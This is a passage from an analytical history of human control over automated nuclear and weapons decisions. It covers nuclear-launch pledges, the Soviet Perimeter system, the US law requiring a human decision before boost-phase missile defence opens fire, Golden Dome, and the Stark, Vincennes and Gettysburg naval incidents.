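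Later in 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a statement on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches, according to War on the Rocks. In November 2024, after a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, the American and Chinese governments both published a sentence affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control for Biden, told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement", but he considered it a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts.

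The American and Chinese texts differ in scope. The 2022 policy extends to actions critical to "informing" the president, which should include judging whether a warning is real. The 2024 sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would allow software to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order, even if the president had three minutes to decide and no other source of information.

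Neither text specifies what the human must know or how much time they must have, and neither gives one country a way to check the other's compliance. The 2022 wording also does not define which actions are "critical". McGuire, who supports the pledge, wants artificial intelligence throughout the warning and communications systems and would reserve only the decision to use the weapons for humans. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone to account.

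Congress put a related principle into law in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which makes it American policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This is firmer than a statement in a policy review because a new president cannot simply drop it, but the act contains no penalty. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

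In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of artificial intelligence in nuclear command. The resolution does not bind governments, and the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, did not vote for it.

In 2026 the pledges still stood, but governments had done little to build on them. Lawfare reports that President Trump is not known to have withdrawn from the understanding with China. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, called China's statement a valuable first step. They said that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments still have to turn the principle into practical safeguards.

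These pledges may prevent a future loss of human control, but they do not restore any, because they describe what these governments were already doing. The United States has never let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and nothing publicly known suggests that Britain, France or China has. Russia, which inherited the system closest to automatic launch, has made no such pledge. The Soviet decision to keep officers in the bunker, if the accounts of it are right, did more to preserve human control than any of the later pledges, though it too only prevented a loss.

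Perimeter reduced control as measured by rank, because a few duty officers could launch most of the country's missiles once their superiors had switched the system on and lost contact. It raised the level of automation by removing the missile crews, and raised it further if Blair's description is right. But it gave leaders more time, because they no longer had to decide before the warheads landed.

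| Measure | Soviet forces before Perimeter | Perimeter, if the officers could refuse | Perimeter, if they only carried out procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 2: machines reported an attack and people decided | 3 in the bunker; no action by missile crews | 4 or 5 once activated |
| Most junior person whose decision was enough | The General Secretary, with the agreement of military leaders | A few duty officers, after activation and loss of contact | Whoever activated the system, in the leadership or the General Staff |
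| Time to decide | Until after the first explosions, if the leaders survived | For leaders, no deadline once they had activated it; for the officers, unknown | None after activation |

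## Missile defence and the American law requiring a human decision to fire

A country can wait to retaliate until the first warheads explode, as Soviet planners apparently intended, but it has to shoot missiles down before they arrive. Its best opportunity comes in the first three minutes of their flight. In December 1987 Congress barred federal agencies from developing command systems that could open fire at that stage without a human decision. It was responding to President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which ended in the 1990s. The law matters again because President Donald Trump ordered a new missile shield, Golden Dome, in January 2025, and its managers want to automate it.

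### How many seconds a person would have

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for a few minutes, during the boost phase. In the post-boost phase, a small vehicle at the missile's tip releases warheads and decoys one after another. These coast through space for most of the half-hour flight, the midcourse phase, and then fall through the atmosphere in about a minute. During the boost phase, defenders face one bright target that still carries all its warheads. By midcourse they have more time, but they have to pick out the warheads from many other objects.

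The physicist Frederick Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, gives figures for the boost phase. Solid-fuel missiles typically burn for about 170 seconds, but one from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after burning for only 150. A defence in orbit probably could not fire until 45 seconds after ignition, even automatically. If assessing the launch takes another 30 seconds, the interceptor has

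$$150 - 45 - 30 = 75\ \text{seconds}$$

to reach the missile. A person would not have the 30 seconds to himself, because Lamb expects the defence usually to need at least that long to determine whether the rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack course. An officer who waits for the answer has no time to consider it, and one who decides sooner is acting on an unfinished assessment.

More interceptors would allow more time. One in low orbit stays within range of a given place for only seven to ten minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome 'affordability' hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, so most of them are out of position at any moment. With 30 seconds for assessment, Lamb calculates that the United States would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to defend against a single missile, and 40,000 against ten launched together. Longer deliberation leaves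 each interceptor less flying time and so a smaller area to cover. If that area grows with the square of the flying time, another 30 seconds of thought would raise the 4,000 to about

$$4{,}000\times\left(\frac{75}{45}\right)^{2}\approx 11{,}000.$$

This rough estimate ignores the time an interceptor takes to accelerate, so the real number would probably be higher. The cost of thousands of extra interceptors is a strong financial reason to take people out of the decision.

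People have needed much longer than 30 seconds to understand real launches. In March 1980, American officers needed about seven minutes to establish that a Soviet training launch was harmless. A boost-phase defence would have had to fire or hold back several minutes earlier. Mistakenly shooting down a test missile or a satellite launcher would be far less serious than a mistaken nuclear strike, but the country that launched it might treat the interception as an act of war.

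### Safeguard's computer-run nuclear battle

The United States had already built one missile defence that would have operated too fast for people to direct. Safeguard, which the Army installed in North Dakota to protect Minuteman silos, had two kinds of nuclear interceptor. Spartan, with a warhead of about five megatons, would attack incoming warheads above the atmosphere. Sprint, smaller and much faster, would attack those that got through. By then air resistance would have slowed the lighter decoys and exposed the real warheads, but only seconds would remain to intercept them.

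A radar near the Canadian border could detect warheads roughly 3,000 km away, about seven minutes before impact at 7 km a second. Safeguard's computers would sort the objects, predict their paths, assign interceptors and guide them. The crew could supervise, but nobody could have aimed a Sprint interceptor by hand. The Patriot system later used some of the software.

Because the interceptors were nuclear, the crew needed a release from the president or from a commander with advance authority before using them. Satellites might have given a president enough warning to decide, although he would have been considering retaliation in the same few minutes. After the release, the computers could run the battle without a separate human decision for each shot.

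Safeguard became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. A treaty with the Soviet Union limited it to 100 interceptors, too few to stop a large attack, and the nuclear explosions of those interceptors could have blinded its radars. The Army began closing it in February 1976 and kept only the long-range radar, for early warning.

### Could anyone trust the software?

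Reagan proposed a new national missile defence in March 1983. Planners of the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) considered lasers and interceptors in orbit. The system's software would have to track thousands of objects and assign weapons to them within minutes. David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, joined a panel advising on the software and resigned in June 1985. He explained why in a set of essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

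Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust such a program. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it will behave under the loads in between, but they cannot do this with software, because one wrong digit can change everything the program does. Nor can they test every case. If a program's behaviour depends on just 60 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion, and a computer checking a million a second would need more than 36,000 years to get through them.

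Large programs become dependable as people use them and correct the errors that testing missed. An SDI program would run under real conditions for the first time during a nuclear attack, against an enemy trying to do what the program's designers had not expected. The battle would be over before anyone could find a fault. SAGE never faced a real attack either, but its officers had minutes to notice that something was wrong.

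*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that supported SDI, replied that realistic tests were possible because a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. That is true, but a simulation includes only the decoys and tactics that its designers thought of. Simulations can also be dangerous. If NORAD's computers had controlled automatic weapons in November 1979, the simulated attack on their screens might have triggered them.

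The panel that Parnas had left agreed that a single, centrally controlled program would be too fragile, and recommended many groups of weapons that could fight with little coordination. Engineers could test each group more thoroughly, and a fault in one need not disable the others unless they all contained the same error.

SDI's managers could also argue that the shield did not have to be perfect. According to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), one aim of a first system was to deny Soviet planners confidence that an attack would succeed. An unreliable shield might achieve that, because the attacker could not test it either, but it would be a poor basis for Reagan's larger hope of making nuclear missiles obsolete.

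Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether engineers could meet SDI's software requirements. In 1988 OTA judged that there was a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Requiring human approval would have dealt with only half of this problem. A person can stop a program from firing at the wrong object, but can do little in two minutes if it fails to fire at the right ones.

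### What section 224 requires

Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), Public Law 100-180, forbids any federal agency to "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" the development of command systems that would permit strategic defences to open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The ban applies only to systems for defence in the boost or post-boost phase of a missile's flight.

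Members of Congress had raised the issue several years earlier. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials acknowledged that a boost-phase defence might have to act before anyone could consult the president. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anybody had told Reagan that he would be left out of the decision, and George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, said that he himself had not.

Congress was also using its control of funding to restrain space weapons. It restricted tests of an antisatellite missile from September 1983, and in 1986 it withheld funds for a research centre to support SDI. Section 224 also restricts funding and appears among the act's limits on SDI spending. The act includes reasons for its provision on the research centre but none for section 224, so the section's connection with the 1984 hearing is an inference from their shared subject.

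The word "affirmative" is the strongest part of the section, because a system that fires unless somebody stops it (level 4 on the five-level scale) does not need an affirmative decision. The section also applies to what a command system would *permit*, so a promise to leave its automatic mode switched off might not be enough. It binds the whole federal government until Congress changes it, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

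The section's limits are just as important:

- It covers only the boost and post-boost phases. The same orbiting interceptor could fire without human approval at a warhead in midcourse, as far as section 224 is concerned.
- It sets no minimum time and does not say what the person must know. An officer who approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds would satisfy it.
- It names no rank. "Appropriate" could mean the president, a general or a lieutenant at a console.

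The section also leaves unclear what counts as a decision to "initiate" fire. Suppose that during a crisis a general orders the defence to shoot at anything that rises from a certain region in the next six hours. He has made an affirmative decision, but he made it before there was any missile to judge. If that is enough, the section prohibits very little, because somebody always has to switch a machine on. The section's heading, under which SDI's architecture is to "require human decision making", also suggests that Congress wanted more.

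At the other extreme, the section could require a person to approve every shot separately. The word "initiate" counts against this, since one decision is enough to start firing at several hundred incoming missiles. The most natural reading is a middle one, in which a person must decide to open fire after an attack has been detected, and computers may then assign the interceptors. That would resemble Safeguard after its release, except that the person would have seconds to decide.

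### Is the law still in force?

The official compilation of the 1987 act still contained section 224 in February 2025, and the notes to the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, still listed it that August. The notes describe it in the past tense, as if it had expired, but they use the same tense for neighbouring provisions and explicitly mark those that Congress has repealed.

The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, almost certainly did not repeal section 224. A later edition of the notes to the U.S. Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget* records that the act repealed a 1984 provision on technical data, but lists section 224 with no repeal.

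The 2026 act did change the policy surrounding the rule on human decisions. Congress struck out the U.S. Code's statement that national policy was to rely on nuclear deterrence against large attacks by near-peer countries. The House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities*, a summary of the act, says the new policy reflects the goals of Golden Dome and mentions no change to the rule. A defence against hundreds of missiles needs far more automation than one against a few, so the new policy makes the unchanged rule harder to follow.

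Congress has not yet settled what the law will require after fiscal year 2027. The U.S. House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 13 May 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee reported the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 15 June. Section 224 stands unless the final act repeals or amends it.

For much of its life, section 224 had little to restrict. The historian Aaron Bateman recounts in *The "Golden Dome": The History of Missile Defense Programs and Their Consequences* that the United States stopped developing space-based interceptors in the 1990s and turned to ground-based midcourse defence, mainly for political reasons after the Cold War. In 2017 Congress ordered work on a new space-based layer to intercept missiles in their boost phase. It left section 224 in place, so it either thought the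 two laws compatible or did not consider the older one.

### What officials say about Golden Dome

Golden Dome is supposed to join satellites and interceptors on the ground and in orbit into one defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, called it "layered, integrated, and automated" in April 2026 (Jane Edwards, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, 2026).

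On 14 September Guetlein was more specific, saying that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that, as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). On the five-level scale, he was describing a system that moves from level 3 towards level 4 when the danger of a mistake is greatest. Read naturally, section 224 would still require a person to open fire in a boost-phase defence, but it would not restrict automation in midcourse.

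Marcia Holmes, Guetlein's deputy, told a conference in early 2026 that artificial intelligence would "help to rapidly present options to decision-makers", which keeps a person in the loop. She also expected autonomy to reduce staffing and running costs. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD wants to replace systems that depend on human-speed decisions with an automated network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. No person can approve a response that quickly, so for at least some responses, people could be involved only in setting the network's rules or switching it on.

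Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argues that defence against massed missile attacks needs command systems that decide without human input (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, also see no time for a human to decide on each shot.

Porter's argument does not depend on interceptors in space. In March 2025, she and Michael Griffin, another former Pentagon official, had appeared at an event held by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2025), which campaigns for missile defence. Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say* reported that both doubted a boost-phase defence from space could work at all. If they are right, the United States might build an automated shield only for the later phases of a missile's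 flight, and section 224 would not apply to it.

Supporters also contend that missile defence can give the president more time. At a Reagan Foundation discussion with Guetlein, another speaker described his job as giving the president more time and more options. A working shield could allow more time to decide whether to retaliate, since a president who expected to stop a small attack would have less reason to fire back before it landed. But someone or something would have to fire the interceptors within a minute or two to provide that time.

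Whoever writes the system's rules will make many of its decisions in advance. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* recommends that such systems record what they detected, which options they scored and which version of the software was running. These records would help investigators after a mistake and might lead to better rules, but they would not let anyone prevent the first mistake.

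### The programme in late 2026

Golden Dome did not yet have working interceptors in orbit to defend the country against missiles. Twelve companies were competing to develop them, and all appeared to have passed the first stage, which covered designs and component tests. They still had to build prototypes, show that they worked in space and connect them to the rest of the system. *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* (Albon, 2026) reports that the goal was an initial capability by 2028 and that Guetlein had not committed to production.

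The programme held a major test in New Mexico in June. The Pentagon's independent test office did not oversee it, and a separate body was leading the evaluation in coordination with that office. Parnas's objection still applies to a large attack, whoever runs the tests. Engineers can launch a few targets and simulate hundreds more, but they cannot rehearse against an enemy's real missiles and tactics.

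Funding was the more immediate problem. The official cost estimate had risen to $185 billion. Congress had provided $25 billion in 2025, but for fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $17 billion through a separate spending bill, which stalled, and only $400 million through the regular budget. Guetlein warned in August that without a solution "there is no Golden Dome because there is no funding". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Defense Daily's *Guetlein On Golden Dome* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised to pursue the separate bill whatever the election result.

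Section 224 is a weak example of recovered human control, because it prohibited a kind of weapon that the United States had not built. The closure of Safeguard comes closer, because it retired a system in which computers would have run a battle fought with nuclear interceptors. Later American defences destroy warheads by colliding with them. However, Congress closed Safeguard because it doubted the system's military value, and Golden Dome's managers now plan more automation with non-nuclear weapons.

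| Measure | Safeguard, 1975–76 | Boost-phase defence under section 224 | Golden Dome as officials describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 3 for releasing the weapons; close to 4 for the battle that followed | 3 for opening fire; possibly 4 afterwards | 3 in peacetime, moving towards 4 as the threat grows |
| Most junior person whose decision was enough | The president, or a commander with advance authority | Anyone at "an appropriate level of authority" | Unclear |
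| Time to decide | Up to about 25 minutes for the release; seconds for each Sprint | No legal minimum; at most about 30 seconds in Lamb's example, which the assessment may use up | The same for the boost phase; several minutes or more in midcourse |

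## Warships: the Stark, the Vincennes and automatic guns

Warships carry some of the oldest weapons that can pick a target and fire without waiting for a person. Navies wanted them because missiles that fly just above the waves leave a crew very little time to react, but captains have often kept them on a more cautious setting. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, and the ship did not fire in its own defence. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. In both cases people controlled the weapons and used that control badly.

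### The Phalanx gun

In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles. In 1982 an Argentine aircraft fatally damaged the British destroyer *Sheffield* with an Exocet, a French missile that skims a few metres above the sea. A ship's radar may detect such a missile only about 80 seconds before it arrives. The US Navy's last defence is Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun with its own radars and computer, which entered service in 1980. It works in four steps:

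1. A search radar scans around the ship. The computer discards objects that are moving away, are too slow or too fast, or could not hit the ship.
2. A second radar locks on to any object that remains, and the computer works out where to aim.
3. In automatic mode the gun fires as soon as the target is close enough. In manual mode an operator has to fire it.
4. The radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until the target is gone. The gun then goes back to searching.

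The gun also has a standby mode, in which it has power but does not search, and a "hold fire" control that stops it from shooting.

Phalanx fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. If a missile crosses the last *D* metres at *v* metres a second and an operator takes *h* seconds to approve, the gun has time for roughly

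$$N = 50\left(\frac{D}{v}-h\right)$$

rounds, ignoring the bullets' own flight time. With *D* = 1,600 and a missile just below the speed of sound (*v* = 300), an automatic gun fires about 270 rounds. An operator who takes two seconds reduces that to about 170. Against a supersonic missile at 800 metres a second, the same two seconds use up the whole engagement.

The trade-off for this speed is that Phalanx cannot identify friendly aircraft, because it sorts objects only by speed and path. The captain of the *Stark*, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept his gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

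### The settings of Aegis

Aegis, which the *Vincennes* carried, is a much larger system. It links a powerful radar to computers, displays and long-range missiles, and can track many aircraft at once. Published descriptions generally list four settings, though the names vary.

| Setting | What Aegis does | What the crew must do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Detects and tracks objects | Choose the target and order the engagement | 2 |
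| Semi-automatic | Also prepares the engagement | Approve it and fire | 3 |
| Automatic | Carries the engagement up to the point of firing | Take one deliberate action to fire | 3 |
| Automatic special | Fires at any track that meets criteria the crew entered beforehand | Stop it if it is wrong | 4 |

The third setting still needs a person to fire, so the word "automatic" does not reliably show who decides. In the fourth, the crew makes its most important decisions when it writes the criteria, perhaps hours before any target appears. A firing key gives the captain a further check on the missiles.

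### The Stark: an empty chair and a silent gun

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack on the *Stark*. The U.S. Navy (2018) released his report with most of his opinions blacked out, but the findings of fact are clear enough. The frigate was in international waters in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, in which the United States was not a combatant. Iraqi pilots were attacking ships that traded with Iran, and the *Stark*'s officers had received warnings that a pilot might fire without checking his target.

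At about 8:15 p.m. Brindel told the officer in charge of the operations room to watch an Iraqi aircraft flying south. The technician who operated Phalanx left for the toilet at 8:50 and did not return before the attack. At 9:03 the aircraft was 80 km away, and a radar operator asked permission to send it the standard warning. The officer in charge told him to wait. Two minutes later the aircraft turned towards the ship, but nobody in the room noticed.

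The pilot fired his first Exocet at about 9:07. The officer in charge noticed the aircraft's turn in the same minute and sent another officer to the unmanned weapons control console. The ship's second-in-command, who had come in on routine business, was sitting in the chair and had to be asked to get up. At 9:08, as the pilot fired again, the *Stark*'s crew was radioing him to ask who he was. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later, killing 37 sailors. The first did not explode, but its burning fuel did more damage than the second's warhead.

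Accounts of the gun's mode differ. Brindel said it was in manual and there was no time to switch to automatic. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* quoted officials who were puzzled by this, because in manual the gun should at least have sounded an alarm. Sharp found that the gun had been in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had put it in manual. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put it in standby at about 9:08. If either of these last two accounts is right, the gun's silence can be explained without a malfunction.

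A badly connected wire sometimes made Phalanx fail one of its tests, and the automatic tracker on the air-search radar was out of order. But Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

Automatic mode alone might not have stopped the missiles. They came from ahead and to the left, and the ship's superstructure blocked the Phalanx gun near the stern. In automatic mode the gun could have fired without an operator, but the crew still had to turn the ship to give it a clear shot, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* noted that they never did.

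### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* and another American ship were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Iranian fighters also used the airport. About three minutes after take-off, one of the *Vincennes*'s two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the operations room.

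Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the *Vincennes*'s data tapes with the crew's testimony for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The tapes and testimony diverged within three minutes of the airliner's take-off.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 87 km away, sending the code 6760, of a kind that civil aircraft use | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
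| 10:20 | Climbing through about 6,200 feet; still only 6760 | Reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 37 km unless it turned away; he agreed but told them to warn it first |
| 10:22 | About 10,000 feet, 37 km away | Captain Will Rogers chose not to fire yet |
| 10:23 | Above 11,000 feet and climbing | An operator began to report that it was descending |
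| 10:24 | Nearly 13,000 feet at launch; 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles left the ship |

All 290 people on board died. The airliner had been inside its assigned air corridor and had climbed steadily from take-off. Its pilots had not answered the ship's warnings, probably because they were busy talking to air traffic controllers and were not listening to the emergency frequency.

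The false identification began with a real signal, a military code that the ship's identification supervisor received. Aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio query with a code. The supervisor had a separate instrument that displayed the replies from one small area at a time. He pointed it at the airliner on take-off, but the area did not move with the aircraft, so for almost 90 seconds he was sending queries to Bandar Abbas. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, because radio signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather. Aegis, which attached each code it received to a particular track, never recorded a military code for the airliner.

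The false reports of descent are harder to explain. The operator who made most of them had a small screen that showed the correct height. Fogarty suggested that the operator might have confused height with distance, which was falling, or called out distances that others heard as heights. Several of the crew later remembered a height of 7,800 feet. The tapes show that the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

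### The two track numbers

Aegis gives each object a track number so that operators on different ships can refer to it. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft had shared a number over the data link between ships during the period he examined.

His own timeline is also consistent with a simpler explanation. At 10:22 an operator who had earlier been following the airliner as 4474 called up that number for five seconds and got a different aircraft, about 200 km away. Later writers have suggested that somebody asked about the old number and received the wrong aircraft's height. The recorded figures only partly support this. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the ship reported for its target and well above the airliner's 385. But it was at 11,900 feet, which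 cannot explain the ship's figure of 7,800 feet. At least one operator did mix up the numbers, but there is no evidence on the tapes that the mistake reached the captain.

### Did the crew trust the machine too much?

One lesson people draw from Flight 655 is that the crew trusted a computer too much. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, use the case and other air defence failures, including later attacks on airliners, to examine how people work with such systems. They argue that the shift from operating weapons to supervising them has left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". To keep real control, in their view, operators must understand how the system works and what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's output.

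The opposite lesson is that the machine was right and frightened people misread it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported this version when the findings leaked in 1988, and the tapes strongly support it. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Medical officers who advised Fogarty described "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening distort new information to fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the aircraft's height on the screen in front of him, but he said he trusted the sailors calling it out because he had worked with them and had "no reason to doubt them".

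The Pentagon had an interest in protecting Aegis's reputation, so its verdict deserves some suspicion. But the frigate *Sides*, about 30 km away, also tracked the airliner climbing and received a civil code from it. The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft no threat, although his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

The second lesson is therefore nearer the truth, with two qualifications. The first is that, although the disaster was caused by human error, the design of the equipment made that error easy. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show changes in an aircraft's height, and the identification instrument could go on checking an empty patch of sky or a different aircraft without warning the operator. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended a display that would show whether an aircraft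 was climbing or descending.

Trust in Aegis did matter away from the ship. The regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had no live data from the ship and could not check what the crew told him. The U.S. Department of Defense lists his confidence in Aegis among his reasons for agreeing to the attack. But he was relying on the crew's reports, which contradicted the Aegis data, so his confidence in the system helped persuade him to accept the crew's error.

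A fully automatic ship might still have shot down the airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify a type of aircraft. In automatic special mode, the outcome would have depended on the criteria the crew had entered, and a crew expecting an attack might well have entered some that a silent aircraft flying straight at the ship would meet.

The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired, given how little time was left and how much else looked threatening. Crist's view is more convincing, because Rogers had already held his fire once, at 37 km, when he believed the aircraft was an F-14 but did not yet think it was diving at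 him.

### The influence of the Stark

Rogers was working under rules revised because of the attack on the *Stark*. Crowe wrote that the new rules made clear to commanders that they did not have to be shot at before they responded. Commanders also knew what had happened to Brindel. A Navy review had recommended a court martial for him and for the officer in charge of his operations room, and both left the service with reprimands.

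There is less evidence about Rogers's own thinking. Fogarty listed "the Stark incident" among 16 factors behind the decision and mentioned the thought of it again when he discussed stress. But the released part of Rogers's own list of reasons does not include the *Stark*. He cited the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, intelligence warnings about the 4 July weekend, the unanswered radio calls and the reported descent. These reasons were enough to explain his decision without the *Stark*.

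Recent experience may also have misled the ships' crews. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. A crew that had learned from those challenges would expect an aircraft from Iran that did not answer to be military. Yet well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week, and nearly all had stayed too far from the ships to be challenged.

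The attack on the *Stark* certainly made it easier, under the rules, for a captain to fire first, and probably made it harder for him to wait. The evidence does not show that Flight 655 would have survived if the *Stark* had not been hit. Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was twice as far away as it was when he fired.

### When Phalanx did fire

The first of two later accidents involving Phalanx happened on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when Iraq fired anti-ship missiles at an American and British force off Kuwait. The battleship *Missouri* launched chaff to decoy the missiles. According to the usual account, the Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* was in automatic mode, mistakenly targeted the chaff and opened fire, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody died. Someone had put the gun in automatic mode, but nobody chose its target or ordered it to fire.

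On 4 June 1996 an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target over the Pacific for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx gun hit the aircraft instead, and its two crew members ejected and survived. In this case a person had given the order to fire. Investigators concluded that an officer gave it before the aircraft had left the area the gun could engage. The gun then locked on to the aircraft rather than the target.

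A veto could not realistically have prevented the first accident, because a burst lasts a few seconds and the crew had no warning of it. Better timing could have prevented the second. In both, the gun worked as designed, shooting at something that looked like an incoming missile. The fault lay in letting it fire automatically where other things might look the same.

### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

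Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both jets came from the aircraft carrier the cruiser was protecting. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser mistook the jet it shot down for one of these missiles. The jet's crew saw the cruiser's missile rise and at first assumed it was aimed at something else. No one was seriously injured.

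The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025 (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). The 152-page report described failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of a possible attack on friendly forces, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

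Despite the faulty equipment, the investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and thought that people at several levels could have prevented it, Task & Purpose reported. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on board, meaning people willing to challenge a mistake.

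The *Vincennes* had lacked the same thing. In 1988 one officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but nothing else changed. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. The later investigators held a captain to a stricter standard and did not accept bad information as a sufficient defence. This standard slightly strengthens human control because it gives captains a reason to question what they are told, but the investigators applied it only after the ship had fired its missiles.

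### Raising and lowering automation within minutes

When the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, one of its two Phalanx guns was broken and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. An operator could have moved the working gun from level 3 to level 4 at once by releasing the hold. Crews can lower the level just as quickly when friendly aircraft are nearby. These changes are too brief to count as lasting reversals, but they mean that Phalanx and Aegis raised the highest level of automation a navy could use without determining the level it would use on a given day. When the *Stark* was attacked, it was using less automation than its automatic gun was built to provide.

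The rank of the officer who could order a ship to fire changed less than the degree of automation. Captains had always had the right to defend their ships, and the rules issued after the attack on the *Stark* let them use it sooner but did not extend it to lower ranks. Aegis could detect aircraft at long range, which gave a captain more time to decide on the open ocean but not near an enemy airfield.

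| Measure | *Stark*, 1987 | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Phalanx in automatic mode | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 2, with the gun in standby | 2 or 3: people chose the target and fired | 4 | 2 or 3: the captain decided to fire |
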